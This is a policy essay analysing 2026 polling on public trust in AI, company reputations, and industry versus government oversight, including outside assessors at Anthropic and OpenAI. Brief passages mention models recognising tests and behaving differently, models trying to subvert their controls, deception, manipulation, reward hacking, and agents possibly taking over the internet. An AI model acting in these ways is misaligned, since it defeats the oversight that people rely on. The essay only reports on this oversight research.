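| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Lange |
| Unfavorable view of AI | 51% (September 2026) | 45% (early October 2026) | Navigator Research |

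The two largest increases, in concern and in anger, came before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. On September 7, NBC News (2026) published another survey, of more than 7,000 adults, in which 70% were more worried than excited about AI. The September appeals can't have caused those increases or the worry in the NBC survey.

Earlier warnings might have eroded trust in the industry. Tangermann blames the industry's "fearmongering," and Axios says that executives' predictions of job losses are fueling Americans' apprehension. Neither separates the effect of the predictions from that of actual layoffs. In May 2026 the software firm Intuit told its staff that it would cut 17% of its workforce. About half of Americans feared in June that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).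 In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a Minnesota truck driver says he can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He could probably see the threat to his job without a warning from an executive.

Doubts about the quality of AI's answers don't seem to explain the growing hostility either. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

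Gallup's figures are hard to reconcile with a simple backlash against warnings. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually between 2023 and 2025, although Altman and Amodei had warned of extinction at the start of that period. It fell in 2026 but remained higher than in 2023 or 2024. In Morning Consult's tracking, trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened while use of AI kept rising (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). Any loss of trust caused by the warnings would therefore have taken more than two years to appear. But Gallup asks about businesses in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of their bank or employer.

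The September change in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is easier to connect with the executives, because the pollsters began their interviews within a week of Amodei's call. The 39% who saw AI's effect as negative was the largest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. But the increase from August may be only sampling error. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true change could range from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

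Even a real increase could have several causes. Journalists had heavily covered the Hugging Face incident, Jacob Coxon's resignation, job cuts, and calls for federal action from Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of the president.

In the same poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. This doesn't show that the appeals reduced trust, because Amodei himself said the industry needed to do more. Someone who admired his honesty could have given the same answer as someone who thought him reckless.

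Fifty-five percent also said slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. The executives did not create this preference. In a July 2023 YouGov poll reported by Axios, 72% preferred slower development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The lower figure in 2026 doesn't necessarily show a decline, because the pollsters worded their questions differently.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But in early October, 83% of Americans told Navigator Research that they were unfamiliar with Amodei, who started the appeals. If both figures are right, at least half of the public had followed the news without knowing of him. Any effect on trust was therefore probably greater for AI companies in general than for Anthropic.

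AI's net favorability in Navigator's surveys rose from −9 in September to +1 in early October. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that change is roughly 8 points, so the improvement is probably real. Among Republicans, net favorability rose 16 points, to close to its December 2025 level. September's news may have frightened them only briefly, or Trump's White House meeting with the executives may have reassured them, although 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Either way, these figures show no lasting damage from the appeals.

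Comparing different polls would misrepresent the trend. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll, also by Ipsos, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. Opinion probably did not sour by 18 points in a month. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad.

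The CBS polls raise a similar problem because their findings cover different subjects, so they don't show that concern grew. In May, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and doubted that the government would ensure its appropriate use. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

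### Why Anthropic's reputation is better than OpenAI's

Comparing companies avoids some of these difficulties, because bad news about AI affects all of them. Anthropic has warned about AI often and at length, and it ranked 15th of 100 brands in the 2026 Axios Harris reputation list, while OpenAI ranked 68th. A company can evidently warn the public often and still have a good reputation. It is harder to tell whether the warnings helped, because Anthropic has no earlier score for comparison.

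Anthropic's products are one possible explanation. Purchasing data from Ramp, cited by the trade publication Digiday, show that 56% of organizations with a generative AI vendor used Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI on a similar measure in May, but also describes high costs and recent lapses in service. People who find Claude useful at work may think well of the company without having read anything by Amodei. But some businesses may have chosen Claude because Anthropic seemed careful, in which case the warnings contributed to sales.

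Anthropic's ranking may also depend on who had heard of it, since far fewer voters recognized its name than OpenAI's. If Harris counted only ratings from people who knew a company, as reputation surveys often do, then fewer people rated Anthropic, and a larger share of them were probably satisfied users. Among people with an opinion in Morning Consult's spring polling, Anthropic led OpenAI in trust by only about seven points, a much smaller gap than 53 places in a ranking suggests.

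The third explanation is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic kept its restrictions on how the government could use its models, and OpenAI signed a deal instead. Digiday reports scores from the analytics firm Pulsar for how positive the narrative about each company was. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 out of 100 before the deal to 63.9 afterward, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3.

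Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI before the dispute, so the dispute can't explain its whole advantage. The gap grew by 8.9 points, 6.2 of them from OpenAI's fall, which suggests that the dispute hurt OpenAI more than it helped Anthropic. These scores also come from a period when some users were boycotting OpenAI, and people who publicly join a boycott are not typical Americans.

If the dispute did improve Anthropic's reputation, it is better evidence for the value of accepting a business loss than for the value of warnings. Anthropic lost government business by keeping its restrictions, whereas publishing an essay about extinction causes no such immediate loss.

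If candor itself made executives better liked, Amodei should be better liked than those who warn less. Navigator's October survey gives little sign that he is. The last column of the table excludes people who had no opinion.

| Executive | Favorable | Unfavorable | Favorable among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 36% | 56% | 39% |
| Sam Altman | 13% | 22% | 37% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 27% | 53% | 34% |
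| Dario Amodei | 6% | 12% | 33% |

Amodei was rated about as well as Zuckerberg, who disputes the idea that AI will eliminate most jobs. So few people knew Amodei that his figure could easily be several points too high or too low, and views of Musk and Zuckerberg reflect much besides AI. The ratings also measure whether people like an executive, not whether they trust him. But if frankness about AI's risks made executives much more or less popular, these ratings should have shown it, and they didn't. Anthropic's good reputation doesn't seem to extend to Amodei, who writes its warnings.

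## What this implies for industry-led and government-led oversight

An executive can warn about AI and call for a law without having any part in enforcing it. Under industry-led oversight, companies write, adopt and enforce safety rules themselves, alone or through a joint body. Under government-led oversight, a law or a public agency sets the rules and can compel companies to comply. Most Americans choose the government when pollsters offer only these two options, but the preference looks weaker when pollsters offer more.

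### What people choose when offered both

The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It asked whether AI companies should develop their own safety standards and judge for themselves whether they meet them, or whether the federal government should set standards for the most advanced models and evaluate the companies (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). Voters preferred the government option by 62% to 24%, and the rest were not sure. They also preferred mandatory government review of advanced models before release to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%.

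Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favored both government-led standards and mandatory review. Democrats favored government-led standards by 67% to 23%, Republicans by 61% to 25% and independents by 57% to 25%. Democrats favored mandatory review by 70% to 19%, Republicans by 62% to 24% and independents by 62% to 22%. Support for mandatory review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

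In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute compared eight questions about federal oversight to test whether the result depended on wording. Voters chose between two approaches in the first five questions in the table and supported or opposed a single proposal in the last three.

| Question | For oversight | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
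| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
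| Federal testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

The eight questions describe different policies, so they are not really eight wordings of one question. A voter could want a review like the one for new drugs but not want the government to test models for national security risks. The table is better evidence that most voters like many kinds of oversight than that wording makes no difference.

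In the AI Policy Institute's figures, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the only alternative was no regulation. The institute calls the differences between the parties negligible and says the widest is 11 points, on export controls, but this one is 17 points. The six-point difference on government-led standards could easily be chance, because with about 350 people in each party and the institute's stated margin of error, the margin on a difference between parties is roughly ten points.

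The institute wrote the questions itself, so their wording matters. Before choosing who should lead, voters read that companies understand the technology best and that the risks could affect the public and national security. They were not told at that point that officials might be slow or know too little. Earlier questions had mentioned red tape and slower innovation, but also bioweapons and nuclear attacks. In 2023 the institute had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This gives some reassurance about the institute's respondents, but it can't show that the wording was fair, because YouGov used the same wording.

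Voters' choices also depend on the alternative they are offered. In the institute's questions about local data centers, 57% of voters chose a ban when the alternative was data centers with no rules for AI, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centers with safety guardrails. Company-led standards may have done badly for a similar reason, since the institute described companies assessing their own work. Some of the 62% might have switched to company-led standards if outside experts had done the assessing.

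Many people seem to want both government and industry to set rules for AI. In a Gallup survey, 54% of Americans said the government should make the rules for companies developing AI, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16% wanted each company to make its own rules. A larger majority, 72%, wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release.

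Support was much more divided when Just Capital, an organization that promotes responsible business, asked 1,000 American adults on August 18, 2026 who should monitor AI development and safety. According to Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), the most popular answer was a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, chosen by only 23%. An industry coalition of AI technology leaders got 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress 11%. One in five were not sure.

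Together, the three bodies made up of industry people total 42%, well ahead of the federal agency. This comparison somewhat understates support for government, since Congress would oversee one of the three and respondents could also choose a congressional committee. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most Americans want to keep the industry out of oversight. Differences between the two polls could explain the contrast. Just Capital asked all adults rather than likely voters, offered more options, and asked about monitoring rather than setting standards. It also described the industry bodies as groups of leaders or experts, which sounds better than companies evaluating themselves.

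People who used AI every day leaned further toward the industry, with 29% choosing the coalition and 18% the association overseen by Congress. Yet 78% of them also supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72% of Americans overall. People can evidently want AI to slow down and still want the industry to monitor it.

In the largest experiment on this choice, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called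 a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people have to weigh it against others.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They chose proposals that gave authority to government only about 3 points more often than proposals that gave it to private bodies. If Lundgren and Tallberg set the features of each proposal independently, half of the pairs had the same kind of authority on both sides, which dilutes the effect. In the other half, people would have chosen the government about 53% of the time. By comparison, 72% of those who made a choice in the AI Policy Institute's poll picked the government.

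The 53% is an average across countries with different preferences. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, people favored the government for police and military uses of AI but had no clear preference for workplace uses. So Americans probably prefer government-led oversight, but perhaps less strongly than a question with only two options suggests. They may also care more about what the rules are for than about who enforces them.

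The evidence conflicts on whether distrust of the companies explains the preference. In the seven-country study, neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government had a significant association with support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found significant associations for both in a 2023 American survey. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. However, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation," which almost anyone can accept, while Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced systems. Trust may matter more when a rule would stop a company from doing something. If so, an executive who earns the public's trust could weaken support for the strictest laws, including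 some he has asked for.

### How voluntary action can reduce demand for a law

Companies can also reduce demand for a law by acting before legislators do. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with voluntary programs in which firms promise to limit their harm to the environment. In their experiments, relatively modest programs made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek much tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

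The results for activists and officials are the most striking. Malhotra and colleagues recruited the activists with help from Audubon, the bird conservation group. These activists presumably know better than most voters how little a modest program achieves.

A voluntary program can leave the public worse off even if it does everything its sponsors promise. Suppose that a strict law would prevent 80 of every 100 serious AI incidents and has a 50% chance of passing, while a voluntary program would prevent only 20. All these numbers are invented. If the companies do nothing, people can expect to avoid 0.5 × 80 = 40 incidents. If the companies adopt the program and this cuts the law's chances to 20%, people can expect to avoid

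0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32.

In this example, the program does net harm if it pushes the chance of a law below one in three. But if the law had only a 10% chance without the program, the program would be worth having even if it reduced that chance to zero, because it would prevent 20 incidents, while a 10% chance of the law would prevent only 8 on average. Two people who agree about everything a company has promised can therefore disagree about whether to welcome its program, because only one of them thinks Congress is about to act.

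A second experiment suggests that companies cannot easily reduce public support for regulation by regulating themselves. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people in Switzerland, where a national referendum had raised the question of how to regulate Swiss firms' conduct abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Support fell when companies regulated themselves, but it fell substantially only when the voluntary initiative was credible.

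*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models how regulators, activists and firms that can regulate themselves interact. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the cost of administering rules but causes delay. The intuition is that a regulator who expects companies to act has a reason to wait, and so does a company that thinks the regulator might not act.

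None of these studies involved AI, and their results would carry over only if several conditions held. One is that the public knows about the voluntary action. Participants in an experiment learn about a program from the researchers, but in October 2026 most Americans had heard little or nothing about the White House meeting at which six AI companies signed a safety accord.

People would also have to believe the companies, which Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause makes harder. A promise that outsiders can check should reduce demand for a law more than one that depends on the company's own judgment. The voluntary measures that supporters of regulation most admire may therefore be the most likely to replace the law they want.

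The industry would also have to act together. Six companies signed the accord, but only Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait. If Malhotra and colleagues' result applies, a measure adopted by only one company should affect demand for a law less than the accord does.

Finally, people would have to see the voluntary action as a substitute for regulation. Dario Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as a start and says companies cannot solve the problem alone, so a listener who accepts this should want a law more. An accord that the president celebrates as a success is more like the environmental programs, because it suggests that someone has dealt with the problem.

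Just Capital found that 51% of Americans thought a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI companies, including 18% who thought it would increase it a lot. If people can predict their own reactions, and if trust weakens support for restrictions, as Bullock and colleagues' survey suggests, then a pause might make a law restricting AI less popular. But both assumptions are uncertain, and a small gain in trust would not matter much to a bill that two-thirds of voters support.

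Researchers could run a simple, direct test by describing a real bill to all participants and telling a random half that the leading companies had already agreed to similar safety tests. Some of that half could also read that outsiders check the tests, or that one large company had refused to join. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI.

### The best case for each approach

Companies know things about their models that outsiders do not, some of which matter before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo says late tests are not enough because a company may use a model internally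 long before releasing it, and because the danger can depend as much on how the company monitors the model as on the model itself. Models can also recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Mandatory review before a model's public release is the most popular form of government oversight, and most voters want it, but it would not have prevented an incident that happened before release.

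Companies can also act faster than legislators. Anthropic could start its 14-day waits as soon as it chose to, and it can change the length if 14 days turns out to be wrong. The same rule in law might take a year to pass and much longer to amend. But a company can loosen its own rule as quickly as it can tighten it, so speed is an advantage only while the company wants to be careful.

The best argument for government oversight is that it can bind companies that would rather not take part. Voluntary rules constrain only the careful companies, which is the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its pledge to pause. A law that covers every developer removes that excuse. Courts can also hear appeals against a regulator's decisions, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the only outsiders who can vote out a chief executive are shareholders, whose main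 interest may be profit.

Americans distrust their government about as much as they distrust AI companies. Some of their distrust of government is about competence and some is about motive. A voter who thinks officials don't understand AI might be satisfied if the government hired better experts. A voter who thinks a president would use regulatory power to punish a company he disliked would want court review, fixed criteria and published reasons, all of which take time.

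People can prefer government oversight to industry oversight without trusting the government very much. They may just want the rules enforced by someone with less at stake than the companies. Outside assessors appeal for the same reason, and relying on them doesn't require the public to trust an executive or a politician.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives outsiders the most access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. It is also working with the nonprofit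 SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can then tell the public whether it thinks each removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

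METR's right to comment on redactions matters because readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a customer's name or an embarrassing test result. METR had done something similar in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of that pilot, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions.

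Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its conduct. If METR finds that an Anthropic model is dangerous, it can tell the company and then the public, but it cannot stop the company from using the model. Bad publicity might make Anthropic act, especially now that its shares trade publicly, but that depends on whether journalists and investors pay attention.

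OpenAI's program involves more organizations but gives them less access. The company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Two of the assessors have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, testing and internal use, and check whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week assessment of how well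 OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task).

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program does not meet Altman's September 12 pledge, though he thinks it plausibly meets the weaker commitment in the White House accord. He also praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this.

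On December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. It had insisted from the start on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as evidence that the models were safe.

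People can learn something from these arrangements without trusting either chief executive, but they have to trust the assessors. There is some reason to think many would, since researchers at universities and nonprofits were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety in the Future of Life Institute's survey. But an assessor works at a company's invitation, and one that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the temptation for an assessor's staff to impress a future employer, but the assessor would still depend on the company for access. A law could remove that dependence by requiring every developer to admit evaluators and having someone other than the developer choose them.

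### The federal framework and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the U.S. government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

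Lawfare had good grounds for that view. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return to the market until July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI may not have seen this as an ordinary request.

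The AI Policy Institute finished its survey on June 11, the day before the government acted against Anthropic, so its respondents were choosing government-led oversight in principle, before seeing this example of it. Some might have found the episode reassuring because the government showed that it could stop a powerful company within days. Others might have been alarmed that it did so without a law written for the purpose.

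The framework also does little for public accountability. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Voters can't judge whether officials test models well or treat companies equally if they don't know what the tests are.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who can publish | Who can compel |
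|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR researchers with access like that of employees | METR, subject to narrow redactions | METR cannot; Anthropic decides what to change |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four organizations, each within an agreed scope | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | The assessors cannot; OpenAI decides what to change |
| Federal voluntary framework | The U.S. government, up to 30 days before release | The government, which has withheld information about the framework | Officially nobody, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |

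The assessors can't stop a model, though they can inform the public. The government has stopped models but has told the public little. Three major proposals in Congress would give the government clearer powers, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas one of the main objections to the bill that Anthropic had circulated was that it would.

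Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding on safety standards because it sets no binding federal ones. The regulator could still block a model, but companies would know less beforehand about how to avoid that. That leaves officials a lot of discretion, which should worry anyone who fears political favoritism.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to the mandatory review that 65% of voters preferred in June. It also puts the burden on the company, which would have to wait for approval rather than proceed unless the government objected. But approval at release has the weakness Apollo described, since a model can do harm while the company is still testing it or using it internally.

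The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with that problem more directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. These evaluators would resemble bank examiners much more closely than METR does, because the government could compel a company to act. Liability would also help by giving companies a reason to look for problems that evaluators have missed.

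The bill's main drawback is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the summer of 2028. If Amodei is even roughly right that AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027, voluntary assessors will have to do most of the checking before the measures begin, and it would be a mistake for Congress to drop the bill because those assessors exist.

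Trahan and Schiff are both Democrats, so at least some of the president's opponents are willing to give new powers to his Commerce Department. Their voters' support may depend on how much the regulator has to publish. If a government evaluator had full access to Anthropic's models but no duty to report publicly, people would have to take an official's word about the models instead of an executive's. METR's terms would be a useful template. Congress could limit redactions to a few categories and let evaluators publish their conclusions and say when they think a redaction is unjustified.
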